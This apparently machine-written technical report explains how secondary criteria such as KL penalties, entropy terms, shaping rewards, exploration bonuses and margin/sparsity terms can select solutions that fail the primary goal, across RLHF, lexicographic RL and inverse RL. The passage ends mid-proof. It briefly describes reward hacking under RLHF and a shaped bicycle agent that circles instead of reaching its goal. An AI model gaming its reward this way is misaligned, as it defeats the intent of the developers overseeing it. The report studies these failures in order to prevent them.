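# When auxiliary tie-breaking objectives undermine the primary goal of a learning method

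## Why a learning method needs a rule for choosing among solutions

A learning method searches through candidate solutions, usually rules or long lists of numbers, for one that meets a condition its designers set. Often many candidates meet it, so designers add a second criterion, such as simplicity or closeness to a starting point, to pick one. Sometimes the second criterion leads the method to a solution that does well on that criterion but fails the original condition, or meets the condition in a way nobody wanted.

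An everyday problem has the same structure. A traveller has to catch a 9:00 train and lives 20 minutes' walk from the station. Being on the platform by 9:00 is the *success condition*, the property a solution must have. The *solution set* is every departure time up to 8:40. Since all these times meet the success condition, the traveller needs another reason to choose one, perhaps a wish to stay at home as long as possible. That wish is a *tie-breaking criterion*, an added objective that selects one member of the solution set, in this case 8:40. A more anxious traveller might want the longest possible wait on the platform and leave at dawn, and would also catch the train.

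Some learning problems have many solutions. In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), a program observes behaviour and infers the scores the behaviour was meant to maximize. Many sets of scores fit the same behaviour, and Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that one of them gives zero to everything.

### Policies, rewards and the quantities designers add

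Most of the methods in this report train or study a *policy*, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, or of each answer to a prompt. The usual notation is π(a | s), the probability of action a in state s. For a prompt with two possible answers, A and B, a policy might have π(A) = 0.8 and π(B) = 0.2.

A *reward function*, r(s, a), assigns a score to states, actions or answers. If r(A) = 1 and r(B) = 0, the policy above earns 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8 on average, and a policy that always answers A earns 1. If both answers score 1, every policy earns 1, so the reward alone doesn't determine which policy to choose.

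Rewards can also arrive late. The *value* of a state adds them up over time:

V(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here E is the average over chance, and the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks later rewards. Suppose option A pays 1 now and nothing afterwards, while option B pays nothing now and 2 at the next step. With γ = 0.9, A is worth 1 and B is worth 1.8, so B is better. With γ = 0.4, B is worth only 0.8, so A is better. A policy satisfies *Bellman optimality* when changing its action in any state would not raise this long-run total.

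The *margin* is the amount by which the preferred option outscores an alternative:

margin = score(preferred) − score(alternative)

With γ = 0.9, B scores 1.8 and A scores 1, a margin of 0.8. A margin of 0.01 would also be enough to choose B, but a small error in either score could then reverse the choice.

*Entropy* measures how widely a policy spreads its probability:

H(π) = −Σ π(a) log π(a)

The sum runs over all the options. With natural logarithms, an even split between A and B has entropy 0.69, the maximum for two options. The 0.8/0.2 policy has entropy 0.50, and a policy that always answers A has entropy 0.

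*KL divergence* (after Kullback and Leibler) measures how far one probability distribution P is from another, Q:

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(a) log [P(a) / Q(a)]

The KL divergence between two policies depends on their order. If P is the 0.8/0.2 policy and Q is the even split, KL(P ‖ Q) is 0.19 but KL(Q ‖ P) is 0.22. If P instead always answers A, KL(P ‖ Q) is 0.69 but KL(Q ‖ P) is infinite, because Q gives some probability to an answer that has zero probability under P.

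### Two ways of training language models

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on a reward learned from human preferences. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, breaks it into three steps. Developers first teach a model to follow instructions. Next they collect people's choices between pairs of answers and fit a reward model, a network that predicts those choices. In the usual version, known as the Bradley–Terry model, only the difference between two scores counts: a margin of m gives the higher-scoring answer a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ) of being the one people prefer, which is 50% at a margin of 0 and 73% at a margin of 1. In the last step the developers adjust the policy to maximize

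E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where x is the prompt and y the answer. The *reference model*, π_ref, is the model from which training starts, and β sets the price of moving away from it. Suppose the reference model splits evenly between A and B, and only A earns a reward of 1. At β = 1 the 0.8/0.2 policy scores 0.8 − 0.19 = 0.61, against 1 − 0.69 = 0.31 for always answering A. At β = 0.1 the order flips, with 0.78 for the mixed policy and 0.93 for always answering A.

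Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a checker that marks answers right or wrong. One of Lambert's examples asks for the sum of all primes below 20. The checker returns 1 if the final answer is 77 and 0 otherwise. For code, the checker can run a set of tests and return 1 only if the program passes them all. Training samples several answers to each question, shifts the policy towards the correct ones, and repeats. A one-line solution and a full page of working earn the same reward if both end in 77, so the solution set is large. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) shows that a small KL penalty then determines how the model spreads its probability over correct answers.

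### Three ways a criterion enters a method

The most cautious way to use a secondary criterion is to apply it only among solutions that tie on the primary objective. This is called lexicographic optimization, because a dictionary orders words by their second letter only when their first letters match. In *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022) start with all policies, keep those whose first reward is within a tolerance ε of the best attainable, and maximize the second reward among these. When ε = 0, maximizing the second reward can never reduce the first.

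A learning program works with estimates, which almost never tie exactly, so Skalse and colleagues give their algorithm a small tolerance τ within which it treats two actions as equally good. To guarantee the exact lexicographic answer, τ must be smaller than the smallest gap between the true values of any two actions in a state, which designers generally cannot know in advance. But in the long run, the loss on the first reward is at most τ/(1 − γ), which is 0.1 when τ = 0.01 and γ = 0.9.

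Far more often, designers put everything into one sum:

total = main objective + w × criterion

The *weight* w sets how strongly the added term counts relative to the main objective. A sum is convenient because ordinary optimization software needs a single number to maximize or minimize. But it also lets a gain in the added term make up for a loss in the main objective. Suppose the traveller gets 1 point for catching the train and w points for every minute at home after 8:00, and can leave no later than 9:30. With w = 0.01, leaving at 8:40 scores 1 + 0.4 = 1.4 and leaving at 9:30 scores 0.9. With w = 0.03, the scores are 2.2 and 2.7, so the traveller leaves at 9:30 and misses the train.

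The remaining option is to constrain either the fit to the data or the added criterion, and optimize the other. Both versions have names in work on inverse problems, which recover causes from measurements. *Necessary conditions for variational regularization schemes* (2012) discusses them alongside the weighted sum, which is called Tikhonov regularization in that field. Morozov regularization sets how well a candidate must fit the data and picks the best on the added criterion among those that do. Ivanov regularization sets how well a candidate must do on the criterion and picks the best fit among those that do. For the traveller, the Morozov rule is "be there by 9:00, and leave as late as possible", which gives a departure at 8:40. An Ivanov rule might be "leave no earlier than 8:45, and arrive as early as possible", which gives an arrival at 9:05 because the limit on departure time excludes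 the whole solution set.

The weighted and constrained forms are nearly equivalent when the problem is convex, which means roughly that a blend of two candidates never does worse than the average of the two. *Necessary conditions for variational regularization schemes* notes that a solution of either constrained problem then also solves the weighted one for some weight, unless it already minimizes the constrained quantity outright. Without convexity, a solution of a constrained problem can fail to solve the weighted one for any weight. Suppose three candidates have errors of 0, 6 and 10 and complexities of 10, 6 and 0, where less of either is better. A cap of 6 on complexity selects the middle candidate, but no weight on complexity does, because the middle candidate beats the first only when the weight exceeds 1.5 and beats the third only when it is below 0.67.

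Unlike a lexicographic objective, a constraint also requires someone to set a level in advance, such as a maximum accident rate, and they may choose one that is impossible or needlessly lax. Skalse and colleagues say an advantage of their lexicographic approach is that it needs no prior knowledge of how much safety an environment allows, since the algorithm finds the best attainable level and then holds it. One of their algorithms uses a weighted sum internally, but it keeps readjusting the weights to protect the first reward. A weighted sum can therefore preserve strict priority, but loses it when someone fixes the weight beforehand and gets it wrong.

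A method can also favour one solution without an added term, because of the route its optimizer takes. Lambert calls this implicit regularization and reports a 2026 thesis by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal that, among the many policies that solve a new task, reinforcement learning on a model's own outputs tends to reach those close to the original policy in KL divergence. Even without a tie-breaking criterion, the optimizer therefore favours some solutions over others.

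### Why designers add criteria at all

The simplest reason is that a problem can have infinitely many solutions. *Biomedical Image Reconstruction* (2019) says that in such cases "all we need is a mechanism to pick one of them". If we know only that x + y = 2, then (2, 0), (1, 1) and (100, −98) are equally good answers. Only (1, 1) remains if we also require the smallest sum of squares.

A unique solution can still be unstable. If we add a second measurement, x + 1.01y = 2.01, to the same example, the only solution is (1, 1). If the instrument reads 2.02 instead, the only solution is (0, 2), so an error of 0.01 in the reading moves each number by a full unit. Minimizing the squared errors in the two equations plus 0.1(x² + y²) gives about 0.97 or 0.98 for both numbers with either reading, so the instrument's error matters much less. But the two numbers now add up to roughly 1.95, so they no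 longer quite satisfy x + y = 2. A designer who wanted only to break ties should not accept that discrepancy, although one who added the term for stability would.

The choice among solutions also affects generalization, meaning performance on cases outside the training data. Infinitely many curves can pass through the same ten noisy measurements. Designers usually prefer a smooth one, because they expect that a curve that swings wildly between the points is unlikely to match an eleventh. This preference assumes that the underlying relationship is smooth, and it helps only when that is true.

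In reinforcement learning, an added term can also encourage exploration. A policy that always answers A gets no information about the reward for B, and a reward for entropy keeps it answering B some of the time. Exploration can also be a reason to remove a term. Lambert reports that several teams training reasoning models, including those behind Magistral and Skywork OR-1, dropped the KL penalty so that the model could move further from its starting point. Their training runs had grown longer and their rewards harder to exploit.

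That last detail suggests a purpose unrelated to ties, which is to protect against a faulty objective. A reward model only approximates what people want, and a policy optimized too hard for its score can start to produce answers that score well but read badly, a failure known as reward hacking. The KL penalty is the usual way to prevent this. *KL-regularization Itself is Differentially Private in Bandits and RLHF* (2025) credits the penalty with both preventing reward hacking and maintaining the model's command of language. In Dymetman's analysis of right-or-wrong rewards, the same formula is used to choose among policies that earn the same reward.

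How one should interpret a result depends on why the auxiliary term was added. Suppose a KL penalty lowers a model's average reward from 0.95 to 0.85. If the developers added it to choose among equally good policies, something has gone wrong, because a tie-breaker should not lower the main objective. If they added it because they distrusted the reward model, the missing 0.10 may be the part of the score they did not want the model to be optimized for, which they can check by having people judge the answers. The formula alone doesn't show which interpretation is right, so the first thing to check is the developers' stated reason for adding the penalty.

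## When an added criterion only breaks ties and when it changes the answer

Suppose a program has to choose the option with the highest reward, and its designer adds cost as a tie-breaker. The program scores each option as reward − w × cost, where w is the weight on cost.

| Option | Reward | Cost | Score at w = 0.1 | Score at w = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 3 | 9.7 | 9.1 |
| B | 10 | 1 | 9.9 | 9.7 |
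| C | 9.8 | 0 | 9.8 | 9.8 |

A and B tie for the highest reward, so they make up the solution set, and the designer prefers B because it has a lower cost. Any positive weight on cost ranks B above A. If the weight is below 0.2, the cost term only breaks this tie. Above 0.2, it changes the answer to C, because the one unit of cost that C saves over B then counts for more than the 0.2 of reward it gives up.

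If measurement error raises A's measured reward to 10.1, A wins at any weight below 0.05, and B wins only between 0.05 and 0.2. A strict, or lexicographic, ordering picks A because A and B are no longer tied. It would pick B again if the designer treated every reward within 0.15 of the best as tied, but a tolerance of 0.3 would also count C as tied. Both methods therefore need a number that suits the problem, either a weight or a tolerance.

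### When a small enough weight is safe

A *linear program* is an optimization problem whose objective and constraints are all linear. The choice among A, B and C becomes one if we look for three probabilities that are at least 0, add up to 1 and give the highest average reward. *Nonlinear Perturbation of Linear Programs* (Mangasarian and Meyer, 1979) proved that adding a small enough multiple of a second, reasonably well-behaved function to a linear program's objective still returns a solution to the original program. *Exact Regularization of Convex Programs* (Friedlander and Tseng, 2006) calls this property *exact regularization*, meaning that for all weights below some positive threshold, every solution of the weighted problem also solves the original one. In a linear program, a convex criterion always has such a threshold, and below it the weighted problem returns exactly those solutions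 of the original program that do best on the criterion.

Friedlander and Tseng also give a formula for the threshold. It is 1/μ, where the *Lagrange multiplier* μ is the rate at which the criterion improves as one sacrifices a little of the main objective, starting from the best member of the solution set. In the example, that member is B. Moving from B to C improves the criterion by 1 unit and sacrifices 0.2 of reward, so μ is 5 and the threshold is 1/5 = 0.2. If the rate is infinite, no multiplier exists and no positive weight is safe.

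Friedlander and Tseng generated six linear programs with 1,000 variables each and added the sum of absolute values, a criterion that tends to favour solutions with many zeros. On the problem with the largest solution set, the solver returned 997 non-zero numbers without the added term and 102 with it, and the main objective was equally good. The threshold weight, below which the added term only breaks ties, ranged from 0.00015 to 0.21 across the six problems. To find each threshold, Friedlander and Tseng solved the original problem and then searched its solutions for the one with the smallest sum of absolute values, which is already the answer the weighted sum is supposed to find. A designer who skips that work has to guess the weight. Even when the added term only breaks ties, it may not produce more zeros. On three of 20 further problems, it reduced the sum of absolute values but left more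 non-zero numbers than before.

Curved constraints can leave no safe range of weights. One of Friedlander and Tseng's examples minimizes x₃ subject to x₁² ≤ x₂x₃, with x₂ and x₃ at least 0. Every solution has x₁ = x₃ = 0. The added criterion is |x₁ − 1| + |x₂ − 1| + |x₃|, which favours an x₁ close to 1. With x₂ = 1, raising x₁ from 0 to a small number t raises x₃ by only t², while the criterion improves by about t. For any positive weight w, the gain wt exceeds the loss t² when t is small enough, so any positive weight changes the answer. The change can still be small. At w = 0.1, x₃ is about 0.002 instead of 0, an error many designers would accept.

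### Why entropy and KL terms usually shift the answer

Entropy and KL terms generally change the answer even in a linear program, however small their weight. Mangasarian and Meyer give a simple example of the cause. The original problem is to minimize x when x can't be negative, and the added term is −w√x. The original answer is 0, but the slope of √x is infinite there, so for any positive w, a small enough step away from 0 lowers the new objective. The new answer is w²/4.

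Entropy has an infinite slope of the same kind wherever an option has zero probability. A policy that maximizes average reward plus w times entropy gives each option a probability proportional to exp(r/w), where r is the option's reward, so no option's probability is ever zero. If we ignore cost and use only the rewards of A, B and C, option C gets 6.3% of the probability at w = 0.1 and 0.9% at w = 0.05. The loss of reward is tiny, about 0.013 at w = 0.1, but it stays above zero for any positive w.

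A KL penalty can shift the answer much further, because it starts from the reference model's preferences. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) gives the standard formula for the best policy under the penalty:

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the reference model gives C a probability of 98% and A and B 1% each. The trained policy still chooses C 87% of the time at β = 0.1 and 47% of the time at β = 0.05. The penalty leaves the solution set unchanged only in special cases, such as when all the answers have the same reward or the reference model gives every inferior answer zero probability.

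### Four routes to failure

The simplest mistake is to set the weight too high, as when w = 0.3 makes C win. This mistake is easier to make than it looks because the threshold depends on units. If someone divides all the rewards by 10 and leaves the costs alone, the gap between B and C and the largest safe weight both shrink to 0.02. A designer can detect this failure by training at several weights and checking whether the main objective falls as the weight rises, and can fix it by lowering the weight.

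A small weight doesn't help if the estimate of the success condition is wrong. When noise lifts A to 10.1, lowering the weight from 0.1 to 0.01 changes the choice from B to A. *Lipschitz Continuity of Solutions of Linear Inequalities, Programs and Complementarity Problems* (Mangasarian and Shiau, 1985) shows that the change in a linear program's solution can exceed any fixed multiple of the error in the objective's coefficients. A tiny error can therefore move the answer from one corner of the feasible region to another. This problem arises in inverse reinforcement learning when a linear program uses constraints estimated from a few demonstrations. More data helps, and so does a tolerance about as large as the measurement error.

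A model family is misspecified when it doesn't contain the intended solution. Suppose a model can represent A and C but not B. C then beats A at any weight above 0.067, so a weight of 0.1, which would be safe if B were available, selects C and lowers the reward by 0.2. A bigram model, which chooses each word by looking only at the previous one, can fail in this way when the correct answer depends on words further back. Strict priority doesn't remove the limitation either, because the guarantee that Skalse and colleagues prove for neural-network policies allows an error whose size depends on what the network can represent.

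Finally, the stated success condition may be weaker than the real goal. Suppose A's two extra units of cost come from a safety check that the reward doesn't measure. B then wins at every positive weight and under a strict ordering, so the designer has to change the success condition. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) describes a similar difficulty with agents that are supposed to follow norms. An agent can avoid breaking a norm by acting so that the norm no longer applies. One remedy in the paper first minimizes violations, then minimizes failures to comply with norms that the agent itself has defeated in this way, and maximizes reward last. This limits basic cases of avoidance but can't handle situations where there is a second, fully compliant path to the objective, so the paper adds two more levels of priority for them.

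### Shaping rewards that cannot break ties

Designers often use *reward shaping*, giving a learner extra rewards to guide it towards a distant goal. One kind of extra reward is safe at any weight, but others can lead the learner away from the goal. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) gives the example of a bicycle that loses 1 point for each move and earns 100 at the goal. If the designer adds 3 points for every move towards the goal, a step forward and a step back earn 2 − 1 = 1 point in total, so riding back and forth forever earns more than arriving. Klassen quotes a 1998 experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm in which a similar problem occurred. Their agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

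Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found the repair. The designer assigns a number Φ(s), called a potential, to each state, and adds the following reward for a move from state s to state s′:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

If each state on the bicycle's route has a potential 3 higher than the one before, and γ = 1, shaping adds 3 points to a forward move and subtracts 3 from a backward move. A step forward and a step back therefore total −2 points, as they did without shaping.

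The proof depends on the value of each action, Q(s, a), which is the long-run reward for taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. With shaping, this becomes

Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s)

Potential-based shaping subtracts a state's potential from the value of every action in that state. If A, B and C are worth 10, 10 and 9.8 in a state with a potential of 4, shaping changes the values to 6, 6 and 5.8. C is still worse by 0.2 and A and B are still tied, so shaping can't choose between them. It does change the course of learning. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with these extra rewards makes the same updates as one that starts with the potential added to its initial value estimates.

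Ng and colleagues also proved a partial converse, that any other added reward may lead to worse policies unless the designer knows something more about the environment. A bonus that can break ties therefore isn't guaranteed to be safe in every environment. Some bonuses outside the potential-based family are harmless in particular tasks, but they don't necessarily break ties there either. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) studies a task in which an agent reproduces a dictated sequence, and the total bonus never falls as the number of correct symbols rises. In the version that rewards each correct symbol, the bonus leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged at every weight, but it can't break ties among them because they all earn the same bonus.

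### Methods that put the main objective first

The value-based lexicographic algorithm of Skalse and colleagues estimates each action's long-run value separately for each reward. In each state, it keeps the actions whose estimated value for the first reward is within the tolerance τ of the highest, then filters those in the same way using the second reward. It picks at random among the actions that remain. Occasionally it picks at random from all the actions instead, because the convergence proof requires it to keep trying every action in every state.

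This procedure becomes impractical when actions are continuous, such as turning a steering wheel, so the policy-based version adjusts a neural network directly. It learns the first reward fastest, records the level reached, and increases the weight on that reward whenever performance falls below that level.

Skalse and colleagues compared their algorithms, which gave safety strict priority over task reward, with three methods for constrained reinforcement learning. They ran each algorithm ten times in three simulated environments. When an agent had to balance a pole on a cart without leaving a safe region, their value-based algorithm earned the most reward of the safer methods. On a grid with unsafe squares and occasional random moves, the same algorithm was the safest but earned no reward, because it gave up the whole task for a safer policy. Their two policy-based algorithms were about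 as safe there as two of the constrained methods and earned more reward than any other method. At a busy road intersection, every algorithm learned to reach the destination more often than an agent acting at random, but collided about as often, so strict priority couldn't produce safety that the learner had failed to find.

Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) object in *LPPG-RL* that earlier lexicographic methods for continuous actions need thresholds matched to the scale of the rewards. Their algorithm calculates the direction that would improve each objective, then removes from the lowest-priority direction any part that would harm a higher-priority objective. For example, if the first objective improves along (1, 0) and the second along (−1, 1), the algorithm moves along (0, 1), which improves the second without harming the first.

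Not harming the first objective is a weaker requirement than maximizing it, and learning can stall while performance on that objective is still poor. Qiu and colleagues therefore train on randomly chosen subsets of the top-priority objectives, so that training covers each of them. In a two-dimensional navigation task, their method outperformed two earlier ones, including the policy-based algorithm of Skalse and colleagues. The rule relies on a local approximation, so it holds only for small enough updates.

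A reward described as lexicographic doesn't necessarily give primary criteria strict priority. *EvoIdeator* (2026) trains a language model to generate scientific ideas, using a checklist of five primary and four secondary items. If an idea satisfies at least four primary items, its reward is the number of primary items it satisfies. Otherwise, secondary items count too, to encourage progress early in training. With one point per item, an idea that satisfies all five primary items earns 5, while one that satisfies three primary and all four secondary items earns 7. Secondary items can therefore outweigh primary ones, but they can't break ties among ideas that satisfy at least four primary items, because the reward ignores secondary items for those ideas.

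### Exploration bonuses under a constraint

Designers usually add an *exploration bonus* to help an agent discover rewards, rather than to choose among equally good policies. The bonus rewards the agent for reaching unfamiliar situations, and the training objective becomes task reward + λ × bonus, where λ is the bonus's weight. Random network distillation (RND), a popular version, trains one network to predict the output of another, fixed network and uses the prediction error as the bonus. The error is usually large in unfamiliar situations and shrinks as the agent revisits them.

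*Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2022) uses a small maze to show how a novelty bonus can distract an agent. A goal at the top gives 1 point for every step the agent spends there, and a corridor at the bottom contains objects that change position at the start of each episode. The objects always look new, so the corridor keeps giving the agent a bonus. An agent trained with the RND novelty bonus earned less task reward than one trained on task reward alone.

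Their remedy is to maximize the combined objective only among policies that earn the highest possible task reward. Since all these policies have the same task reward, the bonus can only break ties. The highest possible task reward is unknown, however, so their algorithm, EIPO (Extrinsic-Intrinsic Policy Optimization), trains a second policy on task reward alone and uses it as a moving benchmark. The first policy maximizes

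(1 + α) × task reward + bonus

When this policy earns less task reward than the benchmark, the algorithm raises α, which makes the bonus relatively less important. When it earns more, the algorithm lowers α. In the maze, α fell for roughly the first half-million steps, levelled off as the agent found the goal, and rose after about a million steps.

Chen and colleagues then ran the methods on 61 Atari games, with at least five runs per game. The estimated probability that RND would beat training on task reward alone was 0.49 (95% confidence interval 0.46 to 0.52), so the bonus hurt about as often as it helped. For EIPO the probability was 0.65 (0.62 to 0.67). On a smaller set of games, they tried several fixed weights for RND, and none worked consistently. A weight that made the bonus about as large as the task reward greatly improved the score in *James Bond* but reduced it in *Yars' Revenge*.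 EIPO also beat a version of RND whose bonus shrank on a fixed schedule, with a probability of 0.59. The results are good evidence for adjusting the weight during training, but they don't show that the constraint held exactly. The gains were also less consistent when Chen and colleagues replaced RND with another bonus.

*Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out that EIPO has no theoretical guarantee of leaving the optimal policies unchanged. Some methods do have this guarantee. Potential-based intrinsic motivation, for example, adds the bonus during an episode and subtracts all of it at the last step. Another method gradually reduces the bonus to zero before training ends. But when Forbes and colleagues tested such methods on *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game in which agents rarely find a reward by chance, none outperformed ordinary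 RND. Discounting may partly explain the first method's result. With γ = 0.99, cancelling a bonus of 1 given 1,000 steps earlier requires a deduction of about 23,000 at the end.

ADOPS, a method proposed by Forbes and colleagues, changes the bonus only where it would alter which actions are optimal. It checks that every action that was optimal for the task remains optimal and that every inferior action remains inferior. In *Montezuma's Revenge* it outperformed ordinary RND and the earlier methods with guarantees. Its guarantee depends on accurate values for the task reward and the bonus, but a working agent has only its networks' estimates. The first check also prevents the bonus from breaking ties. A designer who wanted a tie-breaker would keep the second check and let the bonus favour some optimal actions over others.

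A constraint like EIPO's can limit how much task reward an agent gives up for a bonus, but it can't correct a bonus that rewards the wrong experience. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) measures exploration by how well an agent's experience can stand in for what it would have seen under other policies. It constructs one simple environment where policies that maximize several common bonuses, including ones based on visit counts and prediction error, do worse by this measure than another available policy.

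## Margin and sparsity terms in learning a reward from expert behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning succeeds when the expert's policy satisfies Bellman optimality under the inferred reward, but many rewards meet this condition. To choose among them, *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) added two criteria, a large margin and a sparse reward. These criteria always select a reward that meets the condition when the method has an exact model of how each action changes the environment, but they can select one that fails it when the model is estimated, even if the estimates are nearly right.

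### The condition a reward has to meet

Suppose an environment has n states and the reward depends only on the state, so that a reward function is a list R of n numbers. For each action a, a table Pₐ gives the probability of moving from each state to every other state. The program knows which action the expert takes in each state, and we can relabel the actions so that this is always action 1. Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization*, derive the condition as follows. If the expert carries on in the same way forever, the values of the states satisfy

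V = R + γP₁V, so V = (I − γP₁)⁻¹R

where I is the identity matrix. The expert's action is optimal if no other action leads, on average, to more valuable states, which means P₁V ≥ PₐV in every state. Substituting the first line into this gives

(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every other action a.

Everything to the left of R depends only on the environment and the expert's policy, so each pair of a state and an alternative action gives a fixed constraint vector F of n numbers and the condition F · R ≥ 0. The product F · R is the margin by which the expert's action beats the alternative, before discounting.

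A small example has two states, X and Y. The expert's action always leads to Y, and the only other action always leads to X. With γ = 0.9, Y is worth 10R_Y and X is worth R_X + 9R_Y, so the expert's action is optimal when R_Y − R_X ≥ 0. The constraint vector is (−1, 1). Rewards of 0 for X and 1 for Y meet the condition, and so do 99 and 100.

A reward of zero everywhere satisfies every condition in any environment, because it makes each margin zero. But The Gradient's *Learning from humans* points out that all policies are optimal for this reward, so we learn nothing about the expert from it. Zhu and colleagues add that any constant reward has the same defect. For example, if every state has a reward of 5, the agent gets the same reward wherever it goes.

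### Ng and Russell's linear program

To choose among the remaining rewards, Ng and Russell proposed what they call "natural heuristics", which favour a reward that separates the expert's policy from the alternatives as clearly as possible. Their linear program is

maximize Σᵢ minₐ (Fₐᵢ · R) − λ‖R‖₁

subject to Fₐᵢ · R ≥ 0 for every state i and alternative a, with every reward between −R_max and R_max.

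The program takes the margin over the best alternative in each state and sums these margins. It subtracts λ times the L1 norm ‖R‖₁, the sum of the rewards' absolute values, which encourages a reward that is zero in most states. The cap R_max is necessary because multiplying R by 10 multiplies every margin by 10, so the sum could otherwise grow without limit. Ng and Russell added the margin and the L1 norm to choose among solutions. Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe them as choices to give the program a unique solution.

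Zhu and colleagues prove that when the weight λ is above a critical value, the optimal reward is zero, which the criteria were meant to avoid. They suggest setting λ just below this value to get the simplest nonzero reward. Binary search can find the critical value by trying a weight, checking whether the resulting reward is zero, and halving the remaining range.

The margin can cause trouble at any weight. Suppose an environment has three states, and in two of them the expert chooses between two actions. The program estimates the constraint vectors as (3, −1, −2) and (−1, 1, 0), and rewards must lie between −1 and 1. With no L1 penalty, the program maximizes

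(3R₁ − R₂ − 2R₃) + (−R₁ + R₂) = 2R₁ − 2R₃

This pushes R₁ up to 1 and R₃ down to −1. R₂ cancels out of the sum, but the second margin can't be negative, so R₂ must be at least R₁. The answer is (1, 1, −1), with margins of 4 and 0.

The second margin is zero because the program adds the margins together. Raising R₁ by 0.1 adds 0.3 to the first margin and subtracts 0.1 from the second, so the sum increases by 0.2. The program therefore raises R₁ until the second margin reaches zero.

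Now suppose the estimate was slightly off and the second constraint vector is really (−1.05, 1, 0.05). The second margin becomes −1.05 + 1 − 0.05 = −0.10. Under the reward that the program chose, the expert's action in that state is no longer optimal. An L1 penalty doesn't prevent this:

| Weight λ | Reward chosen | Margins on the estimates | Margins on the true vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | (1, 1, −1) | 4 and 0 | 4 and −0.10 |
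| Between 1 and 2 | (0, 0, −1) | 2 and 0 | 2 and −0.05 |
| Above 2 | (0, 0, 0) | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |

Zero reward is the only answer in the table that remains valid despite the error, but it is useless. A small enough λ preserves the largest summed margin, as the results on exact regularization would suggest, but the summed margin is itself only a way of choosing among rewards. Better estimates don't necessarily help either. If the true vector were (−1 − e, 1, e), the second margin of (1, 1, −1) would be −2e, which is negative for any positive e, however small.

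A margin of zero is a problem even when the estimates are perfect. It means that the expert's action is tied with the alternative, so an agent trained on (1, 1, −1) has no reason to prefer the expert's action in that state. Something similar may have happened in an experiment by Zhu and colleagues, who applied the linear program to a 16 × 16 grid with known transitions. The true and recovered rewards were similar (cosine similarity 0.85), and the best policy for the recovered reward matched the expert's action in 94% of the states. The constraints require the expert's action to be at least as good as any other in all 256 states, so in the other 15 or so it must have been tied with the action that the solver picked, apart from rounding error. Some of those ties may also exist under the true reward, in which case they do no harm.

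### Requiring a positive margin everywhere

Komanduru and Honorio begin their repair by treating each constraint vector as a point in n-dimensional space. A reward R defines a hyperplane through the origin, the flat surface at right angles to R, and F · R ≥ 0 means the point F lies on the hyperplane or on the side that R points to. Finding a reward that explains the expert then means finding a hyperplane with all the points on one side.

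Komanduru and Honorio distinguish three regimes. If the points surround the origin, no hyperplane has them all on one side, and the expert's policy isn't optimal for any informative reward. (They say that only zero reward works in this regime, but constant rewards always work too.) In an intermediate regime, a suitable hyperplane exists but always passes through at least one of the points, so every reward that explains the expert leaves some action tied with the expert's. The slightest error in the estimates can push such a problem into one of the other regimes, and they conclude that solving it would take infinitely many samples. In the most favourable regime, some hyperplane has all the points strictly on one side, so infinitely many rewards make the expert's policy strictly optimal.

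They call this last property *strict separability* and measure it with a number β. A problem is β-strictly separable if there is a reward R* with

‖R*‖₁ = 1 and F · R* ≥ β > 0 for every constraint vector F.

For the estimated vectors in the example, the best reward with an L1 norm of 1 is (0, 0.5, −0.5), which gives two margins of 0.5, so the largest possible β is 0.5. When a problem has a small β, even the best reward favours the expert's action only narrowly.

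Their program for finding a reward is a *support vector machine*, a method for separating groups of points by as wide a gap as possible:

minimize ‖R‖₁ subject to F̂ · R ≥ 1 for every estimated constraint vector F̂.

The choice of 1 is arbitrary, because any reward that makes every margin positive can be scaled up until all of them are at least 1. The zero reward can't meet the constraints at any scale. In the example, the program's solution is (0, 1, −1), which gives two margins of 1. On the true vectors the second margin falls to 0.95, which is still positive, so the expert's action remains optimal.

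Ng and Russell's older program also uses a margin and an L1 norm, so the difference in outcome must come from how the two programs use them. The older program's constraints allow margins of zero, and its objective rewards their sum, so a large margin in one state can offset a tie in another. The newer program requires a margin of at least 1 over every alternative and does not reward larger margins. The reward it returns makes the smallest margin as large as possible for a given L1 norm. In the example, the outcome changes because of the switch from the sum to the smallest margin. If we kept the caps of 1, dropped the L1 norm and maximized the smaller of the two margins, the answer would again be (0, 1, −1).

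### Why a small estimation error does no harm

The L1 term in this program encourages sparsity, and it also makes the reward's margin less sensitive to estimation errors. If every entry of each estimated constraint vector is within ε of its true value, the margin of a reward R on the estimates differs from its true margin by at most ε‖R‖₁, because each entry of R is multiplied by a number that is off by at most ε.

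Komanduru and Honorio's proof uses this fact twice, first on R*, the reward from the definition of separability. R* has true margins of at least β and a norm of 1, so its margins on the estimates are at least β − ε. If ε is smaller than β, dividing R* by β − ε makes these margins at least 1. The scaled reward then meets all the program's constraints and has a norm of 1/(β − ε).

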